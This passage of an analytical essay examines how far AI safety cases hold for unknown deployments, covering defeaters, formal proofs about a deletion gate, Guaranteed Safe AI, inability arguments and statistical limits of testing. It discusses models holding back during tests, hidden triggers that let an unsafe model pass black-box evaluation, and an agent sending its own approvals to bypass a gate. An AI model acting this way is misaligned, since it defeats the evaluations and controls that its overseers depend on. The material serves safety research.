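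Barrett and colleagues also calculated that a seven-component fragment of the cyber safety case needed 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% confidence in the conclusion. By the same arithmetic, a hundred independent components at 99.3% would give slightly less than 50%. They caution that their fragment needed every component to be true, and that several different arguments for the same claim might give higher confidence.

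This gives developers a reason to move assumptions into the claim, since doubt about whether customers use the block lowers confidence in Safe but not in h ⊃ Safe. Moving the assumptions doesn't make the customer any less likely to lose her files. A developer could report very high confidence in its safety case only because it has passed the most doubtful parts on to other people.

Feakins and colleagues would resist using context in this way. In the practice they defend, engineers start by describing the system and its context and identifying hazards, the potential sources of harm. They try to eliminate each hazard, reduce the risk from those that remain, and record who accepts whatever risk is left. Working in this order lets engineers change the design in response to what they learn about the context, whereas context added to a finished product is little more than a disclaimer. Feakins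 and colleagues also object that one published cyber safety case supports the claim of "no risk of novel cyberattack" directly with evidence, without an argument. Barrett and colleagues expand this same claim in their example, and the side-claims they found suggest that the objection is fair.

However, Feakins and colleagues do not fully solve the problem of unknown deployments. They concede that it is unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should identify. Their GSN example covers the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. Its top goal, that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, does not refer to any particular deployment. A developer can attach context boxes to such a goal, but will struggle to fill them in without knowing where its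 model will run.

### Can anyone list the right conditions?

Even a careful list of conditions includes only what people thought to describe. A system's operating domain is the written description of the conditions in which it is meant to work. For a self-driving car, it might cover road layouts, signs, weather and other road users. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024), argue that these categories suit humans, whereas a machine-learning component works on arrays of numbers. The inputs it handles well may not fit any category that a person would use. For example, fog makes driving hard for people, but it may not be what makes an image hard for a classifier.

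Ryan and McDermid illustrate this with an image-recognition system that labelled a picture of street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The software kept changing its classification of her, lost information about her path each time, and did not warn the distracted safety driver. Ryan and McDermid think that a more detailed operating domain and more training data would at best close a few gaps, and might give engineers false confidence.

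They propose to examine the trained component to find out where it works, then design protections for the gaps. They would retrain it only if a gap were dangerous and they had no more effective way to deal with it. They admit that they do not know how feasible this is. Someone would have to translate the component's internal numbers into a description that safety engineers can use, and each round of retraining might change the result.

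This objection is strong against conditions meant to predict what a model will do. A developer might list operating systems and account types for the coding agent when its behaviour actually depends on a sentence in a project's notes. The objection is much weaker against conditions that constrain the model from outside. The block on outside writes is such a constraint, so the developer can defend h ⊃ Safe without knowing the model's real operating domain.

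A related worry is that the dangerous assumptions are the ones nobody writes down, because written assumptions can be checked. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety cases frequently contain implicit assumptions, which can lead to false confidence if they go unnoticed. Structuring the argument helps expose assumptions needed to get from one line to the next, as the seven-day example shows, but it helps less with assumptions built into the definitions. For example, the clean-up service that deletes files at the agent's request never appears in the proof of Safe.

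Critics can also object that enough conditions make any claim true but useless. For example, a developer could promise that the agent deletes no outside files if nobody gives it instructions, tools or disk access. Contract theory has a good answer to this. For McGeorge and Glomsrud, a contract is stronger if it assumes less about the environment or guarantees more, so a developer who adds conditions visibly weakens its contract. Long lists of conditions also make a system harder to assemble, because something has to satisfy each extra assumption.

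This answer has limits. Contracts with different assumptions may not be comparable. For example, "safe without administrator rights" is neither stronger nor weaker than "safe without a network connection". Unmet assumptions are also caught only if someone checks for them. Railways employ engineers to do this, but someone installing a coding agent in a hurry probably won't.

### Defeaters

Engineers can use defeaters to record doubts their list of assumptions may have missed. A defeater is a reason a claim might fail or the argument for it might not work. In one of Gohar and colleagues' examples, a safety case for a small drone includes the claim that the battery has enough charge to complete the flight, and the defeater is "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated". According to the research institute fortiss, a defeater in GSN can challenge any element of the diagram, including its context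 and assumptions.

Barrett and colleagues describe three types, which all apply to the coding agent:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a customer's log that shows the agent deleting an outside file.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. For example, the monitor may have missed deletions by programs that the agent started.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim. The telltale names of the decoy files are an example.

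*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes eliminative argumentation as challenging each claim repeatedly and gaining confidence as the doubts disappear. An inference needs no further challenge once it is a tautology, because no undercutting defeater can apply to it. The inference from h and h ⊃ Safe to Safe is a tautology, so the remaining doubts concern h and the conditional itself.

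Safety engineers have always questioned their own arguments, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) observes that they often do so only implicitly. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter kind of safety case, calls for a comprehensive, documented search for flaws in the argument. It recommends countercases, which are full arguments that the main claim is false, because people arguing for a system tend to find what they hope to find. For similar reasons, Barrett and colleagues want challengers from outside the company.

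They also tried to estimate how likely the doubts in the cyber safety case, called defeaters, were to hold. They gave 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model with knowledge up to October 2023, the roles of different experts and combined their estimates over several rounds. Seven of eight defeaters received probabilities between 62% and 73%, including the defeater that developers have limited visibility of the improvements other people make to a model. The exact figures deserve little weight because of the model that produced them. But whatever its probability, this defeater would be a problem for any developer that cannot observe some of its model's deployments.

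The search for defeaters has no natural end, because no checklist can show that a developer has thought of every way people will use an agent. Gohar and colleagues sort defeaters into seven categories, including contextual defeaters, where the surroundings differ from what the safety case assumed. The categories can help an engineer remember to consider faults, human errors, misconfiguration, failed monitoring and the weather. However, they come from only six safety arguments in ten papers, and Gohar and colleagues warn that a list based on past work may miss new kinds of risk.

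Record-keeping is a further weakness. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and finds that engineers document defeaters inconsistently, which makes it possible to game an audit. It proposes a standard card for each defeater, recording who raised it, where it applies, what assumptions it makes and what risk remains after any fix. The cards would help a later reviewer see why an earlier one dismissed a defeater. They have been tried on two case studies but not yet tested with users. The paper also notes that existing systems for updating safety cases rely on triggers chosen in advance and do not handle changes of context.

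There is also little evidence that safety cases as a whole make systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, acknowledge that industries have adopted them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. They also cite the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, which highlighted the risk that safety cases become a bureaucratic exercise. A list of defeaters could easily become one too if the people writing it include only doubts they already know how to answer.

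How the developer responds to a defeater matters more than recording it. Suppose someone points out that the coding agent can ask a clean-up service to delete files. The developer could add the condition that no such service accepts requests from the agent. The claim would still hold under that condition, but each customer would have to inspect their own computer to check this, and most would not. The developer could instead ship the agent in a container that prevents it from contacting other programs on the computer. This would make the agent less convenient but would protect customers who never read the conditions.

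## The view that some properties can be proved for every environment

A container that cuts the coding agent off from other programs protects users whether or not they read the conditions. People who defend assumption-free claims build on cases like this. They argue that a developer doesn't need a list of deployments, because it may be possible to prove that a component does its job in any environment, just as a mathematician can prove a statement about every whole number without checking each one.

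### Treating the environment as an opponent

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) states that the classical method requires a designer to provide a model of the system, a model of the environment in which it will run, and the specification. It adds that a faithful model of the environment may be difficult or even impossible to provide. One response is to assume nothing about the environment and prove that the system meets the specification whatever the environment does.

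Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper, in *Module checking*, distinguish closed systems, whose own state completely determines what they do, from open systems, whose behaviour depends on interaction with an environment. The coding agent is open, since its actions depend on what users type and what its tools return. For open systems, Kupferman and Vardi (1999), in *Robust satisfaction*, give this definition:

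A system M robustly satisfies a property ψ if and only if the composition M ∥ M′ satisfies ψ for every open system M′ that serves as an environment to M.

The symbol ∥ means that two systems are connected so that the outputs of each become the inputs of the other. M′ may be careless or hostile and may have infinitely many states.

Their example is a cash machine that waits for a customer, reads whether the customer wants to deposit or withdraw, takes in or pays out the money, and waits again. Someone who checks the machine as a closed system will find that it can always take in money eventually, because every state has a route to a deposit. But if every customer withdraws, the machine never takes in any money. The property fails in that environment, so the machine does not robustly satisfy it.

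Claims that something never happens are easier to prove. A universal property sets a requirement for all of a system's runs. An environment can only select among behaviours that the system already allows, so if none of them violates a universal property, no environment can cause a violation. Kupferman and Vardi's *Module Checking Revisited* describes a maximal environment, which permits every input at every step. A universal property that holds in the maximal environment holds in every environment. For example, "The agent never deletes an outside file" is universal, but "The agent can always finish its task" is not, because a user might give it no disk space.

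Possibility claims take longer to check. Kupferman and Vardi prove that if such a claim fails in any environment, it fails in a finite one, so a computer can determine whether it holds in every environment. But when the system has internal variables, the time required grows exponentially with the system's size, and they call the general problem "rather intractable".

A definition of "every environment" can also easily be too narrow. Module checking, an earlier method, considered only environments that block some of the system's moves. Under module checking, it is true that once a customer arrives, either the machine can always go on to take in money or it can always go on to pay it out. But some customers may arrive having already decided to deposit, and others to withdraw. The machine can then only take in money from the first group and only pay it out to the second, so neither half of the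 claim holds. Kupferman and Vardi found this failure by allowing the environment to make choices of its own.

Designers often care about only some environments, as in another of Kupferman and Vardi's examples, a machine that sells ham or cheese sandwiches in a vegetarian village. They show that a system guarantees ψ under the assumption φ exactly when it robustly satisfies φ → ψ. This matches the step from h ⊢ Safe to □(h ⊃ Safe). Checking a system against every environment is the special case in which the assumption is "true".

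Bloem, Greimel and colleagues point out in *Synthesizing Robust Systems* that a correct system can behave arbitrarily once the environment breaks such assumptions. For example, h ⊃ Safe puts no limit on what the coding agent deletes after a user turns off the block. Bloem and colleagues want to build systems that degrade gracefully, so that a small number of environment failures causes only a small number of system failures.

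### A gate with one output

Suppose the developer puts a small program, which we can call the gate, between the coding agent and the disk. The gate has one output, a command that deletes one file outside the workspace. At each step it receives one of three inputs: "approve", "request" or "wait". It starts out locked and follows these rules:

| State | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
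| Locked | approve | none | Open |
| Locked | request | none | Locked |
| Locked | wait | none | Locked |
| Open | approve | none | Open |
| Open | request | delete | Locked |
| Open | wait | none | Open |

The developer wants to show that the gate never issues more deletions than it has received approvals. Twenty steps allow 3²⁰ input sequences, or about 3.5 billion, so 2,000 tests would leave almost all of them untried. A proof covers every sequence of every length. Let A be the number of approvals so far and D the number of deletions, and let S be 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is locked. The developer proves that

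D + S ≤ A

at every step. At the start all three numbers are zero, so this is true. After that, only three rows of the table change any of them:

- An approval at a locked gate raises both S and A by one.
- An approval at an open gate raises only A.
- A request at an open gate raises D by one and lowers S by one, which leaves the sum unchanged.

Every possible step therefore preserves the inequality. Since S is never negative, D ≤ A always holds, no matter who or what sends the inputs. The proof doesn't rely on any facts about the agent, its users or the other software on the computer.

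The proof succeeds because the property concerns only signals that cross an interface, and the developer has written down everything the gate can do at that interface. The claim "the gate does no harm" cannot be proved this way, because harm depends on facts that are not in the table, and the developer can add them only by making assumptions about files and people. The gate behaves the same way whether it deletes a duplicate or a hospital's only copy of a patient's record. A user may approve a request without reading it. The agent may also find a way to send the "approve" signal itself, in which case D ≤ A is still true but no longer protects anyone.

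The proof also assumes that the computer runs the gate as written and that no other route to the disk exists. An agent with administrator rights on the office manager's machine might replace the gate or bypass it. The developer has proved a property of the gate for every environment that leaves the gate intact.

### Proofs that allow for any attacker

People who study cryptographic protocols have long needed proofs of this kind, because they have to expect a hostile environment. Gordon and Jeffrey (2002), in *Authenticity by Typing for Security Protocols*, describe protocols in the spi-calculus, a small programming language with built-in encryption. The programmer adds a "begin" event where one party starts to send a message and an "end" event where the other party accepts it. A protocol is safe if, in every run, each end event has its own earlier begin event with the same label. It is robustly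 safe if it stays safe when run alongside any opponent written in the spi-calculus. The opponent may capture, modify and replay messages but cannot forge the events. The gate's property has the same form, with approvals as the begin events and deletions as the end events.

In the simplest example, A encrypts each message with a key that only A and B share, and sends it to B over a public channel. An opponent without the key cannot read the message but can record it and send it again. B then accepts the message twice although A sent it only once, so there are two end events for one begin event. The standard fix adds a nonce, a fresh random number that lets B recognise a repeated message.

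Gordon and Jeffrey assign types to keys, nonces and messages, and a checker applies fixed rules to them. Their main theorem is that every protocol that passes the checker is robustly safe. The method does not limit the size of the opponent or list the states the protocol can reach. Its rules are cautious, so some good protocols fail the check. Gordon and Jeffrey applied the method by hand and rediscovered known flaws in existing protocols.

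They note that the theorem does not exclude attacks that the spi-calculus cannot express, and that it treats encryption as perfect, so it cannot be used to detect a weak algorithm. "Any opponent" therefore means any opponent that the calculus can express, much as "everywhere" in □(h ⊃ Safe) meant every Unix-like system.

Later work builds the restriction into the definition. In *Robustly Safe Compilation or, Efficient, Provably Secure Compilation* (2018), a program is robustly safe if it is safe with any valid attacker attached, meaning one that does not refer to the memory locations relevant to the program's safety. *Robust Safety for Move* (2021) gives a similar theorem for the programming language Move. It shows that the stated invariants of trusted code hold when the code interacts with any valid attacker, provided the code has passed several checks, including one for proper encapsulation.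 Neither definition covers an attacker who exploits a hardware fault to overwrite protected memory.

Such proofs are still valuable. Instead of worrying about everything users and other programs might do, the developer has to worry about whether the machine protects its memory, which engineers can investigate once for all customers.

*System M* (2015) presents a logic for proving that a program is safe even when it runs an adversary's code, without requiring the prover to have all of that code. The developer of an AI agent, who cannot predict the commands its language model will write, could treat the model as the adversary and prove something about the program that runs those commands. The proof would not depend on what the model learned in training or on whether it behaves differently when watched. Tests provide poor support for assumptions about either, which is a strong reason to prefer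 proofs about the software around a model to predictions about the model itself.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers hope to extend this approach from software to AI systems that act in the physical world. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general design in the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). One of its co-authors summarises and defends it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The design has three parts:

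- The world model describes how the AI system's surroundings respond to its outputs.
- The safety specification states the property that the system must satisfy.
- The verifier checks that an output satisfies the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

The AI system submits its outputs to a check, and only those that pass take effect. Defenders of this approach largely agree with critics that the internal numbers of a large AI model are intractable to reason about, and they do not propose to prove anything about them.

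A little notation shows where the assumptions go. Let T(a) be the set of things that could really happen after the system takes action a, W(a) the set of things that the world model allows, and S the set of safe outcomes. The verifier proves that

W(a) ⊆ S,

meaning that every outcome the model allows is safe. But people want to know whether T(a) ⊆ S. This follows only if T(a) ⊆ W(a), which means that the model allows for everything that could really happen. No verifier can prove this, because it compares the model with the world. In the terms used earlier, the safety claim is valid relative to the world model, and the world model can be a very long list of hypotheses.

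But a model can be correct without being exact. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The 2025 reply calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it may include outcomes that could never happen but must not leave out any that could. A looser model is more likely to be correct, but the verifier then has to show that more outcomes are safe. If the model included every outcome, the guarantee would need no assumptions about the world, but the verifier would reject almost every useful action. It is an open question whether a model can be loose enough to be correct while still letting the verifier approve useful actions.

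### Physical and social settings

Critics doubt that such models exist outside a few well-understood domains. The most detailed criticism in the 2025 reply comes from Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that any proof will concern a simplified picture of the world. For example, the proofs for the lander that carried NASA's Perseverance rover to Mars covered the design of its onboard software but not the landing itself, and a short circuit or faulty transistor could still have made the software fail.

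The reply answers some of Dickson's points well. He claims that a guarantee would require detailed data about the initial state of the world. But a loose model is enough to prove that a quantity stays under a limit, even if only the range in which it started is known. He also objects that nobody can prove a failure rate of zero. The reply points out that a proof can instead put an upper limit on a probability, such as a chance of at most 1% that a component exceeds 15 °C while in operation.

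The reply also has a good answer to the objection that guarantees will cover only short periods. In one design, an advanced controller runs a machine while a simpler, more cautious controller stands by. The verifier checks that, over the next two steps or so, the machine will stay in a condition from which the cautious controller can recover. If it predicts otherwise, the cautious controller takes over. The verifier does not have to show that the advanced controller will always be safe, because a short guarantee renewed at each step can protect a system for a long time if a safe fallback exists.

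The mismatch between model and world is harder to deal with. The reply recommends a runtime monitor, which compares what happens with what the model predicted and switches to a safer mode when they differ. The monitor checks T(a) ⊆ W(a), which the proof does not establish. One commenter, who had turned down co-authorship of the position paper, overlooks this in objecting that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. However, a monitor helps only if it detects the mismatch before the damage is done. An electrical grid may give some warning before it fails, but if the coding agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person, the monitor will detect the mismatch too late.

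The reply largely concedes the point for social settings. Its author does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally, and considers it less suitable wherever the outcome depends on what individual people do. Suitable domains include electrical grids, supply chains and managing research processes.

Another commenter asks how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A third suggests assuming that people are safe from manipulation as long as they receive fewer than N bits of information from an AI system. This builds on the reply's idea that if a verifier accepts only answers that are provably correct and provably unique, an AI system can convey at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer. The third commenter admits that nobody knows a good value for N, and that the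 system could also leak information through its response time.

The dispute over DNA synthesis shows the difference between a property at an interface and a property of the world. Dickson does not expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines. The reply suggests guaranteeing that a virus will not infect humans by checking each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. Its author admits that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities and that such a cautious check would also reject some helpful gene therapies. In a comment on the reply, Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the position paper, proposes a much more modest scheme in which a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the machine would refuse to make any others.

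Omohundro's proposal is another version of the gate. The claim that the machine makes only sequences on the list does not depend on biology, so engineers could try to prove it of the machine alone, for every user, however hostile. The claim that nothing the machine makes will hurt anyone also depends on the board being right about every sequence on the list. Whether to call the result a guarantee of safety depends on how far people trust the board, and the proof has no bearing on that.

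Advocates expect AI to make verification much less laborious. Engineers have already built seL4, a formally verified microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system), but such work has taken a great deal of labour. The reply cites language models' rapid progress at proving theorems. Dickson accepts that AI can help with proofs but argues that many of the greatest difficulties lie in modelling and specification. The inclusions above support him, because a better theorem prover makes it easier to show that W(a) ⊆ S but doesn't help to show that T(a) ⊆ W(a). The reply's author hopes that AI assistants will also help people to write world models and find gaps in them, and wants the models to remain simple enough for humans to audit.

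### A theorem about robust behaviour

These proofs concern what surrounds an AI model. A developer might also hope to show that the model itself keeps behaving well when its input changes. Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that there is a limit to this. His main example is a model that identifies handwritten digits in pictures. The model robustly classifies a picture as a 2 if it classifies that picture and every relevantly similar one as a 2.

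Hornischer uses the symbol □ for "robustly", but here R avoids confusion with validity. Rφ means that the model shows behaviour φ on this input and on all relevantly similar inputs. He leaves open exactly which behaviours deserve trust, and considers four principles that seem reasonable for any trustworthy behaviour φ:

- Factivity: Rφ → φ. If the model shows φ robustly, it shows φ.
- Robustness: φ → Rφ. Whenever the model shows φ, it does so robustly.
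- Countermodels: if the model fails to show φ on some input, there is an input on which it robustly fails to show φ.
- Moore-closure: φ ∨ R¬φ is trustworthy too. This is the behaviour of either showing φ or being hard to trick into showing it.

The robustness principle looks like A ⊃ □A, which is not a law of the logic of validity. Here it is a requirement on trustworthy behaviours, and some behaviours may meet it. The theorem is that all four principles together make every trustworthy behaviour φ trivial, meaning that the model shows φ on either all or none of the inputs similar to the present one.

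A special case shows why this might be so. Suppose that "relevantly similar" means closer than some fixed distance, and that a series of realistic pictures leads from a 2 to a 7, with each picture within that distance of the last. If the model robustly classifies the first picture as a 2, it must also classify the second as a 2. By the robustness principle it does so robustly, so it must classify the third as a 2, and so on up to the picture of the 7. A behaviour can avoid this problem only if the model shows it on every input or on none.

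The general proof does not need a series of pictures. It adapts Fitch's paradox, an argument in the theory of knowledge that if every truth could be known, every truth would already be known. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose the model does not show φ on some input but does show it on a similar one. Then both φ and R¬φ are false on the first input, and so is φ ∨ R¬φ.
2. By Moore-closure, φ ∨ R¬φ is trustworthy. By the countermodels principle, there is then an input on which the model robustly fails to show it.
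3. On that input, the model robustly fails to show φ, so R¬φ is true. But it also robustly fails to show R¬φ, so by factivity R¬φ is false.

This is a contradiction, so no trustworthy behaviour has such a boundary.

Hornischer compares three definitions of robustness and does not conclude that robustness is impossible. In the first, the distance is the same for every input. All four principles then hold, and trustworthy behaviour is trivial within each cluster of inputs connected by small steps. This is harmless if the categories lie far apart, but in many tasks they do not. In the second, each input may have its own distance, however small. The countermodels principle then fails and the trivial result no longer follows, but a typical neural network that recognises stop signs counts as robust however badly its developers trained it. In the third, a behaviour is robust if the model probably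 shows it on similar inputs, for instance with probability above 0.7. Hornischer finds this definition promising but leaves open whether it is satisfactory.

The theorem does not affect the gate, because the gate respects D ≤ A on every input sequence. This makes its behaviour trivial in Hornischer's sense, which is what the developer wants. The theorem is a problem for behaviours that a model should show only in some cases, such as the coding agent refusing harmful requests but carrying out harmless ones. If someone can turn a harmless request into a harmful one by small enough steps, the agent cannot keep a fixed safety margin around every decision. Developers therefore have reason to look for properties that should hold on all inputs, and to be suspicious of a promise that a model will always draw a fine distinction correctly.

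### Inability arguments

The claim that a model is unable to cause some harm also applies to all inputs. An inability argument, like the one in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, therefore seems to support an assumption-free claim about the model itself. Unlike the proof about the gate, this argument is directly about harm.

But the evidence comes from tests, and testers can try only some settings. They usually try to make up for this by giving the model as much help as they can, with good tools, careful instructions and perhaps further training. Let C* be the most helpful setting they manage to build. Their tests can at best show that the model cannot cause the harm in C*. To conclude that it cannot do so in any realistic setting, they need a further premise:

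If the model could cause the harm in some realistic setting, it could also cause it in C*.

This premise requires the testers to have drawn out the model's full ability, a process AI researchers call elicitation. It gives C* the same role as Kupferman and Vardi's maximal environment. If the model fails in the most permissive setting, it fails everywhere. Kupferman and Vardi can construct their maximal environment because they have a complete list of the system's inputs. Nobody has a complete list of the instructions, tools and training methods that might make a language model more capable, so testers cannot confirm that C* is the most helpful setting.

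The premise can fail if a user finds a better way to divide up the task, or if a well-funded group spends a year on something the testers tried for a week. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), outsiders can also train it further. The model might also hold back during a test. These possibilities don't show that an inability argument is wrong, and they are less worrying when the model's test results fall far short of what the harm requires. For example, a model that cannot write a working program is unlikely to design a serious cyberattack with any tools. But when the gap is small, the argument depends heavily on the testers' skill.

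Customers are in a worse position here than with the block on outside writes. The office manager can ask someone to check whether the block is on, but she cannot check whether the testers found the best way to use the model. Even if they did, someone might publish a better way next month.

Inability arguments also stop holding as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability under its own risk framework. OpenAI can therefore hardly argue in a safety case that Astra is too weak to carry out serious cyberattacks. It has to rely on safeguards and on limits on who can use the model's full abilities, and its claims hold only where these are in place. An inability argument may still work for another kind of harm, but it needs separate evidence that testers tried hard enough to bring that harm about.

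## The view that passing tests says little about settings not tested

Inability arguments rest on tests, and so do most other claims about what a model will do without external constraints. Sceptics about testing think a developer can learn a good deal about how a model behaves in tests and still know little about how it will behave in settings the testers did not try, such as on a stranger's computer. Their case is mostly statistical and does not assume that AI models are deceitful or badly made.

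### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the coding agent completes n test tasks without deleting a file outside its workspace. Let p be the probability that it deletes one on a task drawn at random from the same source. If the tasks are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. A rate above 3/n would probably have produced at least one deletion, so 3/n is an upper limit with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this formula to surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has operated on 100 patients without causing a particular injury can rule out only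 rates above about 3%.

For 2,000 clean runs of the coding agent, the limit is 0.15%, or about one deletion in 670 tasks. If customers gave the agent a million tasks a day, it could delete outside files 1,500 times a day, and that rate would still be consistent with its test results.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95% confidence" means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the system would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, but that probability also depends on what they had reason to believe before the tests.

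The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with a high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of tests. For example, 2,000 variations on one programming task might all miss the same fault.

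For unknown deployments, the most serious limitation is that 3/n applies only to tasks from the tested source. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses the engineering term "operational profile" for the probability distribution of inputs and conditions in use. In the simplest case, let F(x) be 1 if a system fails on input x and 0 if it does not, and let P(x) be the probability of that input. The system's probability of failure is then

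Σ F(x) P(x),

summed over all inputs. Two people who use the same program have the same F but different P, so one may see it fail every day and the other never.

For example, suppose the coding agent has a fault that appears only when a project contains a link to a folder elsewhere on the disk. When the agent tidies up the project, it follows the link and deletes what it finds there. A student whose projects contain no links will never lose a file this way, but an office that links its projects to a shared archive could lose files every week.

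Zhao distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often users will run into them. The two can give very different results. In a study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing one that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. To estimate a failure rate, testers must therefore sample tasks as users would, or know the operational profile well enough to correct for the difference, and a developer can do neither if its customers are unknown.

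### Two models with the same test record

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a preprint, calculates how far wrong an estimate can go when tests differ from use. It compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on a trigger, which is a feature of the input or setting. The testers see only the model's outputs. The calculation uses four quantities:

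- ε is the highest probability that a random test input contains the trigger.
- δ is the lowest probability that an input in real use contains it.
- m is the number of tests.
- L is the difference in expected loss between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it, where losses run from 0 to 1.

The testers want to estimate deployment risk, the expected loss in real use. Srivastava proves that whatever method they use, their expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

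(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The proof has five steps:

1. Choose one of the two models by tossing a fair coin, and do not tell the testers which. The unsafe model's deployment risk is higher by at least δL.
2. With probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of the m tests contains the trigger. The two models then behave identically, so the test record gives no clue as to which one the testers have.
3. Even the best method of telling the models apart therefore picks the wrong one with probability at least ½(1 − ε)ᵐ.
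4. Now take any estimate of deployment risk, and treat it as a guess at the model whose risk is nearer. If the guess is wrong, the estimate is off by at least δL/2, half the gap between the two risks.
5. Multiplying the probability in step 3 by the error in step 4 gives (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ. This is a lower limit on the average error over the two models, and the error for the worse of them cannot be smaller than the average.

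The bound can be doubled. When both models would produce the same record, an estimate's errors for the two models add up to at least δL, so their average is at least δL/2.

To apply this to the links, suppose that one test task in 100,000 involves a linked folder, so ε = 0.00001. Half of the office's tasks involve one, so δ = 0.5. The agent always deletes an outside file when it meets a link and never does otherwise, and each such task counts as a loss of 1, so L = 1. After 10,000 tests, (1 − ε)ᵐ is about 0.905, and Srivastava's bound is

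(0.5 × 1 / 4) × 0.905 ≈ 0.11.

This is a large error when the true risk is either 0 or 0.5. The faulty agent has about a 90% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. Its developer could then apply the 3/n formula and report a failure rate below 0.03%. That bound is correct for the test tasks, where the agent fails 0.001% of the time, but in the office it fails 50% of the time.

The developer would need about 300,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of encountering the trigger at least once. But the developer does not know ε, since nobody has noticed that links matter, and so cannot tell whether 300,000 tests are enough.

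Triggers of this sort can be ordinary. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data include little snow but whose owner lives where it snows constantly. Another is a language model whose testers rarely use toxic language, although some of its users often do.

The preprint also shows how much realistic testing helps. Let τ be the largest difference, over all events, between an event's probability in the developer's imitation of real use and its probability in real use. Estimating risk from the imitation then adds an error of at most τL. A developer who could show τ was small would have a good answer to the sceptics, but this requires knowing something about real use. In the example of the links, τ is about 0.5.

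### Testers who choose their inputs or look inside the model

A competent tester can choose tasks deliberately instead of drawing them at random. She might wonder what the agent does with linked folders, and a single test with one would reveal the fault.

Srivastava's theorem about testers who choose their inputs is much weaker. The bound is (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is about 0.000002 with the numbers above. The proof scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs so that every choice of input is equally unhelpful. On average, such a trigger is as rare in use as in tests, so the unsafe model is nearly safe. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that skilled testers will miss a danger that is common in use. Srivastava gets a larger gap by assuming that some functions are infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Whoever holds the key can then fill real use with triggers that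 testers have no practical way to find. This is closer to sabotage than to an ordinary fault like the one with the links.

So when testers choose their inputs, the sceptics' case depends less on the mathematics than on what testers fail to think of. For example, the tester who tried a linked folder had to think of trying one.

Testers who can inspect a model's internals have another option. They can use a probe, a program that reads the model's internal state and reports whether the trigger is active. Let α₁ be the share of triggers that the probe catches, and α₀ the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves alone. Srivastava measures the probe's quality as γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that guesses. If the probe flags a share q of the inputs in real use, the trigger's true share is

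(q − (1 − α₀)) / γ.

For example, a probe with α₁ = 0.9 and α₀ = 0.95 has a quality of 0.85. If it flags 47.5% of the office's tasks, the trigger is present in 50% of them, because (0.475 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.5.

According to Srivastava's theorem, testers can estimate deployment risk to within t, with probability at least 1 − η, from

(18 / γ²t²) ln(12/η)

inputs from real use and the same number from tests. For this probe, with t and η both at 0.05, that is about 55,000 of each. The number does not depend on ε, so the trigger's rarity in tests is no longer an obstacle.

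However, the proof is partly wrong, because its formula for estimating the average loss on inputs with the trigger fails in simple cases. Suppose a probe never raises a false alarm but misses half of the triggers. Every flagged input then contains the trigger, so the average loss on flagged inputs needs no correction, yet the formula doubles it. The figure of 55,000 is therefore unreliable, although the formula for the trigger's share is correct.

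Even a corrected theorem would help little before release. It requires inputs from real use, which a developer with unknown customers doesn't have, and a probe of known accuracy. To measure how many triggers the probe catches, the developer would need examples of the trigger, and could then test the agent on those directly.

### What red-team evaluations establish

In a red-team evaluation, people or programs try to make a model produce harmful outputs. Some critics regard these evaluations as nearly worthless. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, disagrees, and tries to calculate which claims they support. An evaluation has to meet three conditions before anyone can generalise from it to deployment:

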